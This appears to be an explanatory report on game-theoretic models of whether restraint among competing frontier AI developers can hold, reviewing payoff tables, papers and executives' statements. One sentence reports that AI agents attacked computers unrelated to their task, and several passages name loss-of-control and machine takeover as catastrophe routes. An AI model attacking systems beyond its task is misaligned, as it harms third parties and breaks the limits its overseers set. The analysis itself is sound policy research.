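# Whether restraint among competing AI developers survives when some of them fail to keep to it

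## Safe outcomes, equilibria and the ways a developer can fail

A small number of companies and states build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of their day. They compete for customers, investors and strategic advantage, and several of the people in charge have said publicly that this competition makes them go faster than they would like. Economists and game theorists study the resulting problem. Every developer might be better off if all of them went slowly, but any one of them might go faster by accident, in secret, after a change of mind or because it never planned to slow down. The others must choose their own pace without knowing which of these will happen.

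Two heads of AI laboratories discussed slowing development in January 2026 at Davos, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Switzerland. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said on stage that a slightly slower pace might be good for society, but that it "would require some coordination". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expected powerful AI sooner than Hassabis and said he wished Hassabis's longer timeline were right. When the moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down, he answered, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that in a separate session, an interviewer asked Hassabis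 whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined it, and he answered, "I think so."

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with these remarks and credits Amodei with the words "I would prefer that", as does Transformer. But the Forum's transcript and the one in Digital Watch Observatory's *The Day After AGI* (2026) both attribute the line to Hassabis. The difference matters little, since Amodei said much the same in other words. More importantly, Amodei's doubt about enforcement concerned China. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips there, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

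In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could catch up. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis all backed him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026); nobody in China was similarly changing their mind. An Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *The problem with slowing down AI*, pointed out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but their proposals depended on one another's cooperation and, to some extent, on government. Amodei's follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

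### Two games that look alike

In this report, a developer is any company or state that builds frontier AI (the "firm", "player" or "team" in economists' models). A developer shows restraint when it develops slowly enough for safety work to keep up, or stops. It races when it develops at full speed whatever the risk. The outcome is safe when every developer whose actions matter keeps to restraint.

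In a game between two developers, each chooses once between restraint and racing. Each then receives a payoff, a number that represents everything the developer cares about, from profit to its own survival. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs with letters. The table gives the payoffs of the developer in the rows, and its rival faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
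|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | R | S |
| **Developer races** | T | P |

R, the reward, is what each developer gets when both hold back. T, the temptation, is what a developer gets by racing while its rival holds back, and S, the "sucker's payoff", is what that rival gets. P, the punishment, is what each gets when both race. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither developer would gain by changing its own choice alone, and the equilibrium is strict if each would lose by doing so.

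Almost everyone who worries about AI races agrees that joint restraint is better than joint racing (R above P) and that holding back alone is worst (S below P). They disagree about T, the payoff from racing while others hold back. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T is above R and a stag hunt if it is below.

| | R | T | S | P | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
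| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Restrain | Race | Both restrain; both race |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets a payoff of 3 for restraint and 5 for racing if its rival holds back, and 0 for restraint and 1 for racing if its rival races. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A promise of restraint from the rival does not help, because a developer that fully believes it still does better by racing. If they play the game only once, only something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, can keep both restrained.

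The stag hunt is named after a story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Here T is 2. One reason it might be so low is that a lone racer wins the market but also raises the chance of a disaster that would destroy its own business along with everyone else's. A developer whose rival holds back now gets 3 for restraint and only 2 for racing, so it holds back too. If the rival races, it still does better by racing, 1 to 0. The game therefore has two strict equilibria, and the developers can get stuck in the worse one, where both race. To get out, each needs assurance that the other has really slowed.

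Transformer described the executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same label in July, by which time more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development. Both gave the reason that no company will slow down alone, but that is equally true of the stag hunt, where doing so brings a payoff of 0 instead of 1. The two games differ only in whether a developer would also stop once its rivals had, and no laboratory has yet been in that position. Hassabis's "I think so" does not show which game developers are in, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everybody, since 3 is better than 1, and would then be tempted to cheat on it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which game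 they are in depends on how large the risk of disaster is relative to the profit from going further.

### How restraint fails

In both games, a developer does what it has chosen to do, and its rival can count on this. Real developers can depart from restraint in several ways, and a response that suits one kind of departure can make another worse.

A developer may fail by mistake. Amodei proposes an international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own better successors. An opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, objects that nobody has built a way to measure the speed. A company that means to stay under such a limit could exceed it unknowingly if its tests underestimate how much of the next model's design the current model can do unaided.

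A secret breach differs in that the developer knows it is breaking the agreement. It agrees to hold back but secretly goes on training a stronger model. The New Indian Express explains that this would be hard to detect because, from outside, a data centre training a successor model looks just like one answering questions about recipes. The article draws a comparison with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other states could not detect them from a distance.

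A developer can make a promise sincerely and still break it later. Suppose a company promises to hold back its next model until the safeguards are ready, then loses a third of its customers to a rival's new release. Keeping the promise has become harder, so the company reverses it. Vague promises are especially easy to reverse because the company need not admit that it has done so. Berkowitz noted in September that the four executives had yet to show that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

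Other developers never mean to stop, and some say so openly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Refusals like these may be bargaining positions, and a government that refuses today could still agree to terms later. The harder case is a developer that talks of restraint with no intention of practising it. Economists call a player that races whatever the others do a "crazy type", a technical term that implies nothing about sanity; "never-stopping developer" is a plainer name. Fudenberg and Koh include such a player in their model, as a rival that never stops.

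In September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the call to slow down was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to get rules written in their own favour. Slowing down alone would be good evidence of a company's sincerity, but a company that kept going could be sincere too. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the best reply to a racing rival is to race. A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will therefore keep going as long as it expects some important rival to do so, and outsiders will be unable to distinguish it from a company that was never sincere.

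Finally, a developer may depart from restraint without anyone at the company deciding that it should, as when staff ignore a rule or AI agents act beyond their instructions. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task.

A rival usually sees only that the other developer's model is stronger than it should be, and has to guess why. If it takes a mistake for a refusal and starts to race, it ends a restraint that both sides still wanted. If it waits because it thinks a refusal was a mistake, it keeps receiving S while the other developer pulls ahead. The threat of retaliation may deter a company from a secret breach and may make it more careful to avoid mistakes, but it has no effect on a developer that will never stop.

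### Whether restraint pays and whether the outcome is safe

A developer choosing its own pace can at first reduce all these possibilities to one number, the chance that its rival is racing, whatever the reason. This raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether restraint is still the developer's best choice given that chance, and the second is whether the outcome stays safe.

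Take the stag hunt with the numbers above, and suppose that each developer means to hold back but fails to do so one time in ten. So far only the order of the payoffs has mattered. Once a developer weighs chances, their sizes matter too. Against such a rival, restraint brings on average

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7,

and racing brings

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

Restraint is clearly better for the developer, and its rival faces the same calculation, so neither has a reason to abandon restraint. But if each fails to hold back 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both hold back in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases. In the other 19 per cent, at least one of them is racing and the outcome is not safe.

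The gap between choosing restraint and achieving it widens as developers become less reliable or more numerous. If each of two developers fails four times in ten, restraint still has a slightly higher payoff than racing, 1.8 against 1.6, but both hold back only 36 per cent of the time. If each of five developers fails one time in ten, all five hold back about 59 per cent of the time. These chances improve somewhat if failures tend to occur together, for instance because every laboratory relies on the same flawed test. But with two developers and a failure rate of one in ten, the chance that both hold back cannot exceed 90 per cent.

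The two answers differ because a developer's choice depends on what it expects from its rival on average, while safety requires every developer to hold back at once. A developer that thinks its rival will probably hold back can tolerate a good deal of doubt before racing looks better. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, only the most advanced technology determines the current risk, so the danger continues if one firm stops and the other carries on. A single developer at the frontier that never stops is enough to make the outcome unsafe, however well the others behave.

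An outcome can also be safe without being an equilibrium. Two developers might be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gain by racing, and still both hold back because the people in charge think racing is wrong. A new chief executive at either company could end that restraint.

The outcome also depends a good deal on which developers' actions affect safety, and that can change. A laboratory two years behind the leaders may pose no threat to safety today, so the leaders can slow down without regard to it. But slowing down uses up the lead that made it possible, and the laboratory may matter a good deal by the time it catches up. Amodei argues in his essay that the democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

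## When restraint is an equilibrium at all

Mistakes and secret breaches can upset a safe equilibrium only if one exists. In a game played once, this requires the payoff for breaking restraint while others keep to it (T) to be below the payoff when everyone keeps to it (R), as in the stag hunt.

A developer that races against a restrained rival improves its chance of winning, which is worth more when the gap between winning and losing is wider. But it also creates a risk of disaster that joint restraint would have avoided. Whether it does better by racing or by restraining itself too depends on how the gain compares with the risk. Economists and philosophers have modelled this trade-off for AI since 2013. They mostly agree on its form but disagree about the size of the gain and the risk.

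### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its skill and resources) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI, so precautions slow a team down. The AI works with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

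A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race, because teams differ by more than any of them could gain by dropping its precautions, but when μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by taking fewer precautions.

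How much safety the teams choose in equilibrium depends on what they know. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even its own. The n teams then face identical choices, pick the same s and each win with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the gain is εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

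s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, no team gains by cutting corners at all, and full safety is an equilibrium.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. A strong team will probably win, so it has little reason to take risks. A weak team will probably lose unless it cuts corners, and since its precautions matter only if it wins, cutting them does it little harm in expectation. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), or full safety if x is larger than the denominator.

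When every team knows every team's capability, the strongest always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up could narrowly win by dropping to s − Δ, and its AI would then work with that probability. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up lets the leader win only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which limits the leader's safety level to Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time.

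The table gives the probability of disaster, in per cent, that their formulas yield for a few values.

| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams raises it everywhere in the table, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only a weak winner takes risks and five teams are rarely all weak.

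Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, not even their own. Only then is there an equilibrium with no risk. Once teams know even their own capability, there is always some chance that the eventual winner is weak enough, or has a close enough rival, to cut corners. It can be more or less dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, depending on μ and e, as the last two rows show. Developers that publish test scores for each new model are much closer to the case where teams know everyone's capability.

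### One inequality for two countries

That model treats safety as a matter of degree, but a government may face something closer to a yes-or-no decision. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can take over most or all mental work of economic or military importance. The first country receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which stands for loss of control, misuse or war.

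When both keep to the baseline, each expects (A + B)/2. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, and pays c. So racing against a restrained rival pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that accelerating alone gains a country 2 before c is subtracted. R is then 6. If c is 1, T is 7 and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, T falls to 5 and restraint becomes an equilibrium.

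However, c makes no difference when the rival is already accelerating, because the country bears it either way and still gains 2 by accelerating too. A worse disaster can therefore create a safe equilibrium in this model, but it cannot remove the one in which both race.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace that lasts for many rounds, with AGI failing to arrive in any given round with probability p and each country earning something in the meantime. The condition for restraint becomes

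((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < baseline return − return from accelerating alone.

If AGI is probably a long way off, p is close to 1, the left side is close to zero, and whether restraint holds depends almost entirely on the interim returns. With c = 3 and p = 0.9, the left side is −0.11, so restraint fails if accelerating alone brings even 0.12 more per round. This is a particular problem for companies, because a company whose customers want the best model available will probably earn more each year by getting ahead. That extra revenue could outweigh the fear of a distant disaster that sustains the safe equilibrium.

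### A disaster that deters nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a much darker conclusion from a similar starting point. Two states can each deploy an AGI worth V. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise costs both states D. The state that deploys first also pays an investment cost I. In a race where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

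follower: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Leading is therefore better than following whenever πV is above I, however large D is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if πV covers I plus the expected loss from disaster. With π = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 10, a state prefers leading to following once V passes 2, but expects to gain from deploying only once V passes 12. In the range between, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If D rises to 20, the region stretches from 2 to 22.

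So a more damaging disaster widens the conditions for ruinous racing, while in the RAND model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's, higher stakes or higher risk favour restraint. These results conflict less than they seem to. At V = 6 in the example, the leader expects −3 and the follower −5, while two states that both hold back get 0. Deploying alone therefore gives a lower payoff than joint restraint, which is the condition for restraint to be an equilibrium, so the suicide region is a stag hunt. Tan compares leading only with following because the model begins with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. Tan acknowledges this difference from the RAND report.

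Tan still has good reason for pessimism. If V keeps growing, it will eventually pass 12, and one of the states will want to deploy no matter what the other does. A rival that foresees this does better by deploying slightly earlier, its opponent does better by deploying earlier still, and the deployment date moves back towards the point where V is 2. Joint waiting survives only if the states can expect it to last, or if the time they gain makes AGI safe fast enough to close the region.

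Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap among companies. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. Up to a critical market size, firms have a positive expected payoff from achieving AGI. Beyond that size the expected payoff is negative, but they keep racing. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A rule binding all firms could leave each of them better off, which helps explain why some executives build AI while calling for its regulation.

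Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger, if AGI arrives, reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, better-funded firms may be safer when there are few of them, since they can afford to work on safety as well as speed.

### The most reckless developer, and how many there are

In all these models, the first AI to arrive decides the outcome. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) instead assumes that every developer ends up with a product and competes with it. Each chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but past some unknown point they set off a catastrophe in which everyone loses 1. Only the loosest developer's choice determines whether that happens. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize worth π, which may differ between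 developers. A developer's chance of winning rises with its looseness relative to the rest, and α measures how decisive a small advantage is.

A developer that is stricter than the loosest one can improve its chances, without adding any risk, by loosening its restrictions to match. In equilibrium, then, all developers are equally loose, and whether a given level of restriction can last depends only on the developer that wants the prize most. Polborn gives the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, who at first thought it better to lose the war to the Nazis than to run any risk of igniting the atmosphere, which amounts to a π of zero. One such competitor would not change the equilibrium, and Compton later accepted a small enough risk.

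Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium here, because nobody gains by being the only careful developer. Complete safety is not an equilibrium if the danger grows smoothly from zero, because a developer at the edge of the safe range can loosen slightly and improve its chance of winning while adding almost no risk. The best that developers can hope for is an equilibrium in between, which can still carry a high risk of catastrophe. Suppose risk rises linearly and two rivals value the prize at only a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe (π = 0.1). By Polborn's formula, the probability of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is about 7 per cent if α is 3, and about 42 per cent if α is 30, where a small lead nearly decides who wins.

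With five rivals instead of two, the 42 per cent falls to 32. Polborn finds that two competitors are the worst case, at least when nobody values the prize above what they would lose in a catastrophe. But in a later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, he finds that fragmentation raises the risk, as it mostly does in the 2013 model. The results differ because of whose carelessness can cause a catastrophe. In the 2013 model, a team's recklessness matters only if it wins, so a team among many bears less of the danger it creates. In Polborn's, recklessness at any developer can kill everyone, so the danger a reckless developer creates for itself stays the same as rivals multiply, while being slightly less careful becomes less likely to win it the contest.

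Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, favors fewer developers. In his model, each laboratory adds to a shared hazard but counts only its own part of the loss, so each races harder when there are more of them. Together, the three approaches support the view that a new entrant is dangerous if it adds a risk of its own or draws resources from safety to speed, and much less dangerous if the existing rivals are already as reckless as anyone would be.

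### The best case for racing

People who think racing is the dominant choice, the better one whatever a rival does, do not usually deny that AI is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct this view in *Against racing to AGI*, which argues against it. Its proponents assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a "decisive strategic advantage" large enough to dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who gets there first, and that some rival is racing or will race. On these assumptions a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

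Advocates add that slowing down may add little safety. Researchers learn most about controlling advanced AI by studying the most advanced systems, and may need those systems as assistants, so slowing the frontier also slows safety work. If so, restraint avoids a smaller disaster than it seems to, and T moves back above R. Slowing down would also delay the benefits of a safe AGI, from cures to economic growth.

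Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 forecast for the coming decade of AI that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that being months behind could mean being behind permanently. He concluded that any agreement would be extremely unstable because the temptation to break out would be so great. Hunter Ash, another advocate of racing, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. A state can own nuclear weapons for decades without firing them, but with AGI, he argues, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action". A state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so he thinks deterrence would need a probability of doom "well north of 50%".

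Tan reaches a compatible result. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Waiting offers no such protection in the AGI race, because a state that waits may still be destroyed by its rival's mistake.

The argument is even stronger if a developer trusts itself more than its rival. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium", equal to D times the difference between the two chances of a safe AGI. Suppose a state gives itself a 60 per cent chance of building AGI safely and its rival 50 per cent, with D at 10 and I at 1 as before. The premium is 1, which exactly covers the investment, so the state would rather deploy an AGI of any value above zero than let its rival go first. Here a worse disaster does make racing more attractive. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer developer, though at least one must be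 wrong.

### The best case for a coordination problem

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, answers Aschenbrenner and Ash with a calculation. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both sides get 0. Winning with a controllable AI is worth W, and losing to one is worth −W. Whoever builds first loses control with probability q, which costs both sides D. Building alone therefore brings

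(1 − q)W − qD,

and this is below zero, the value of joint restraint, if q is above W/(W + D). Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only if doom is exactly as bad as victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad, 10 per cent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. Since Amodei and Musk have both put the probability at 10 per cent or more, the essay concludes that an agreement is possible by the executives' own estimates.

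How bad losing the race would be does not affect the threshold, because a side cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. It matters only to a side that doubts whether its rival has stopped. In the essay's model, as in RAND's, racing is still the better response to a rival that races.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and describe conditions under which a state would pause even against a racer. They value a safe victory at 1 and a disaster at a loss of C, which can be larger than 1. A state that pauses runs no risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk for a better chance of winning. The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers, which count permanent loss of control as a catastrophe along with extinction. The paper's "pause" is milder than the essay's, since a state that pauses can still win.

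When two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race whose outcome is fairly predictable (σ = 0.1 in their notation), their formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races, a situation they call Trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. The first threshold falls to 0.8 when the winner takes only 70 per cent. Greater uncertainty about who would win also lowers it, because cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning by less.

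An unequal race can be unsafe even if the leader holds back. Suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 95 per cent of the time at equal speeds. It has no need to race, but the laggard will race unless C is above about 3.9, because it has no real chance without cutting corners. The only equilibrium is then for the leader to hold back and the laggard to race. Roussel and colleagues call this unsafe outcome Subversion.

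They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the new government safety institutes. This evidence is rather weak for their purpose because it shows that more people worry about the danger, not that any government values avoiding it 1.6 times as much as a victory. They concede in *The Selfish Moratorium*, their popular account of the paper, that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still see racing as worth the risk.

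Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant the advocates' four assumptions for the sake of argument, but object that a race could end in catastrophe in several ways: an AI that escapes control, a malevolent group that controls one, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that leads to collapse, or a gradual transfer of power to machines. Even if the control problem is easy, the other dangers remain, so racing alone is more dangerous than advocates allow. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but think that no opponent is certain to, and that a country makes its opponent more likely to race by racing itself. Katja Grace, a researcher who has long questioned the arms-race comparison, similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer.

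### Where the two sides part

Most of the disagreement is about how much a developer gains by winning. The 2013 model measures this with enmity, e, which is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. In the LessWrong essay's terms, a disaster nine times as bad as victory is good gives an e of 0.2, and two teams that don't know their capabilities would then choose full safety unless corner-cutting mattered far more than skill. Anyone who thinks losing to a rival is nearly as bad as extinction should set e close to 1 and expect a race.

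Aschenbrenner and Tan put the value of winning very high because they expect it to bring total dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first AGI would give its owner so much. But a reader of the LessWrong essay objected that winning might be worth more to a leader than the essay allows, because superintelligence built soon could let that person live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. There is no agreed way to measure the value of winning.

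Gan tries to infer the pull of the prize from behaviour. In his illustrative scenario, three laboratories race from AI that automates software work to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common rule would extend this period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4 per cent. He attributes the gap to two causes, the contest for the prize and each laboratory's disregard for the harm it does to the others. Removing only the contest closes over nine tenths of the gap, but its share falls to 65 per cent when he averages over the order in which the two causes are removed. However, he set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the speed he had assumed. His result is therefore an estimate of how strong the prize must be if laboratories behave this way, and both the speed and the 75 per cent come from the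 scenario, not from measurements.

All of these models assume that a disaster harms the loser of the race as well as the winner. This assumption makes no difference against a restrained rival, since a developer that races suffers the same loss either way. Against a racing rival, it removes the reason to stay out, because holding back doesn't avoid the loss. In the RAND example with c = 3, if the loss fell only on a country that accelerated, holding back against a racer would bring 4 and racing would bring 3. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and mutual racing would not be an equilibrium. Many smaller harms do fall mainly on whoever causes them, since a company whose product fails pays most of the damages itself, but the harm from an AI that nobody can control would not. If a country could push the loss onto others, racing would become more attractive, a possibility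 that Abraham and colleagues leave for later work.

Whether a second racer adds risk matters just as much and gets less attention. In the RAND report, one accelerating country already brings the full danger, so a second adds none and may as well race too. If each racing country instead added harm of 3, a country facing a racer would get a payoff of 1 by holding back and 0 by racing, and restraint would again be the best reply whatever the other country did. The model by Roussel and colleagues falls between these two cases. For evenly matched states, the risk of disaster is about 12 per cent when one races and 15 per cent when both do, so a state pauses against a racer only if it regards disaster as nearly nine times as bad as victory is good.

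How much danger a second racer adds depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from crossing a threshold, and any one project crossing it endangers everyone, a second racer adds little unless it gets there sooner. If each project separately risks losing control of its systems, two are nearly twice as dangerous as one while the risks are small. The models in which racing is unavoidable once a rival has started all assume the first case, and nobody has yet shown which case fits frontier AI.

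## How much doubt about rivals restraint can bear

A developer may prefer restraint if its rival also holds back, but not know whether the rival will. The four payoffs R, T, S and P determine how much doubt the developer can have before racing becomes the better choice. Game theory has an older and better-known test of whether an equilibrium survives mistakes, but joint restraint passes it too easily for the result to be very useful.

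### Mistakes that shrink to nothing

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, introduced what is now called trembling-hand perfection to rule out equilibria that hold up only because nobody ever does anything unexpected. The idea is that players' hands occasionally tremble, so they take an action they did not intend. Weibull's (2013) lecture notes, *Finite games in normal form, part II*, give a convenient test. Players take every possible action with some probability, if only by mistake, but take any action that is not a best reply with a probability of at most ε. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if play of this kind can approach it as ε shrinks to zero.

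Weibull's example is a company thinking of entering a market that another company controls. If it stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters, the incumbent can accept this, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. In one equilibrium the incumbent plans a price war if the newcomer enters, so the newcomer stays out. The plan doesn't reduce the incumbent's payoff as long as nobody enters. But if there is any chance that the newcomer enters by mistake, the incumbent does better by planning to accept, so this equilibrium fails the test.

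The test is good at exposing empty threats, but it considers only arbitrarily rare mistakes. Weibull points out that every strict equilibrium passes. If a developer would lose something by racing against a restrained rival, restraint remains its best choice as long as the chance of a mistake is small enough. Strict equilibria also pass Roger Myerson's more demanding 1978 version, in which players are far less likely to make mistakes that hurt them more.

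A post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism discussion site, makes the opposite claim about AI races. *Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics* models two equally capable developers who each decide whether to race. Racing ends in disaster with probability d, which gives each developer a payoff of −1, against 0 for the status quo. Otherwise the first to build a friendly AI gets more than the other. The winner can immediately control all other AI development (the "pivotal act" of the title), so the probability of disaster is d whether one developer races or both do. The post states that joint restraint in this game is never trembling-hand perfect, because restraint does not weakly dominate racing, meaning that racing is better for at least one choice the rival could make.

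That condition is too demanding. In a two-player game, an equilibrium passes Selten's test as long as neither player's action is weakly dominated. Restraint therefore has to do better than racing against only one of the rival's possible actions, and if joint restraint is a strict equilibrium, it does better against a restrained rival. The EA Forum note's condition for joint restraint to be an equilibrium is a strict inequality, so joint restraint passes whenever the condition holds. The claim is right only at the boundary, where a developer that races alone neither gains nor loses. The author did warn that they had not checked the results carefully.

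But the worry behind the claim is reasonable. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a rival's win is worth 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50.1 per cent. A developer that races alone expects 0.002 less than it would get under joint restraint, so restraint is a strict equilibrium and passes. Yet a developer that sees even a 2 per cent chance of its rival racing does better by racing. An equilibrium this fragile is hardly better than none for a decision about AI development.

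### The tolerated failure rate

A more useful measure is how large the chance of a failure can become before restraint stops being the best choice. Let q be the probability that the rival races, for whatever reason. Restraint is at least as good as racing if

(1 − q)R + qS ≥ (1 − q)T + qP.

Solving for q gives the tolerated failure rate:

(R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

R − T is what a developer loses by racing against a rival that would have held back. P − S is what it loses by holding back against a rival that races. In the stag hunt where R is 3, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, both losses are 1, so the tolerated failure rate is 50 per cent. The formula assumes that both losses are positive. If T is above R, as in the prisoner's dilemma, racing pays more even when the rival is certain to hold back. If R is above T and S is above P, restraint is best whatever the rival does.

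The rate limits how unreliable a developer can believe its rivals to be and still hold back. A rival will still race against a company that would never break its word if it thinks the company unreliable enough.

In the RAND model, a country gains g by accelerating, whatever its rival does, and loses c to the danger if anyone accelerates. R − T is then c − g and P − S is g, so the tolerated failure rate is 1 − g/c. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, the rate is one third. It rises to 50 per cent if the loss is twice the gain, and to 80 per cent if the loss is five times the gain.

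The game in the EA Forum note behaves less smoothly. A win is worth 1 and a rival's win is worth 0.5, so a lone racer gets 1 − 2d and the developer it leaves behind gets 0.5(1 − d) − d. If both race, each is equally likely to win and gets 0.75(1 − d) − d. R is always 0.

| Probability of disaster (d) | T | S | P | Tolerated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | −0.002 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 1.6% |
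| 52% | −0.04 | −0.28 | −0.16 | 25% |
| 60% | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.30 | 67% |
| 90% | −0.80 | −0.85 | −0.825 | 97% |

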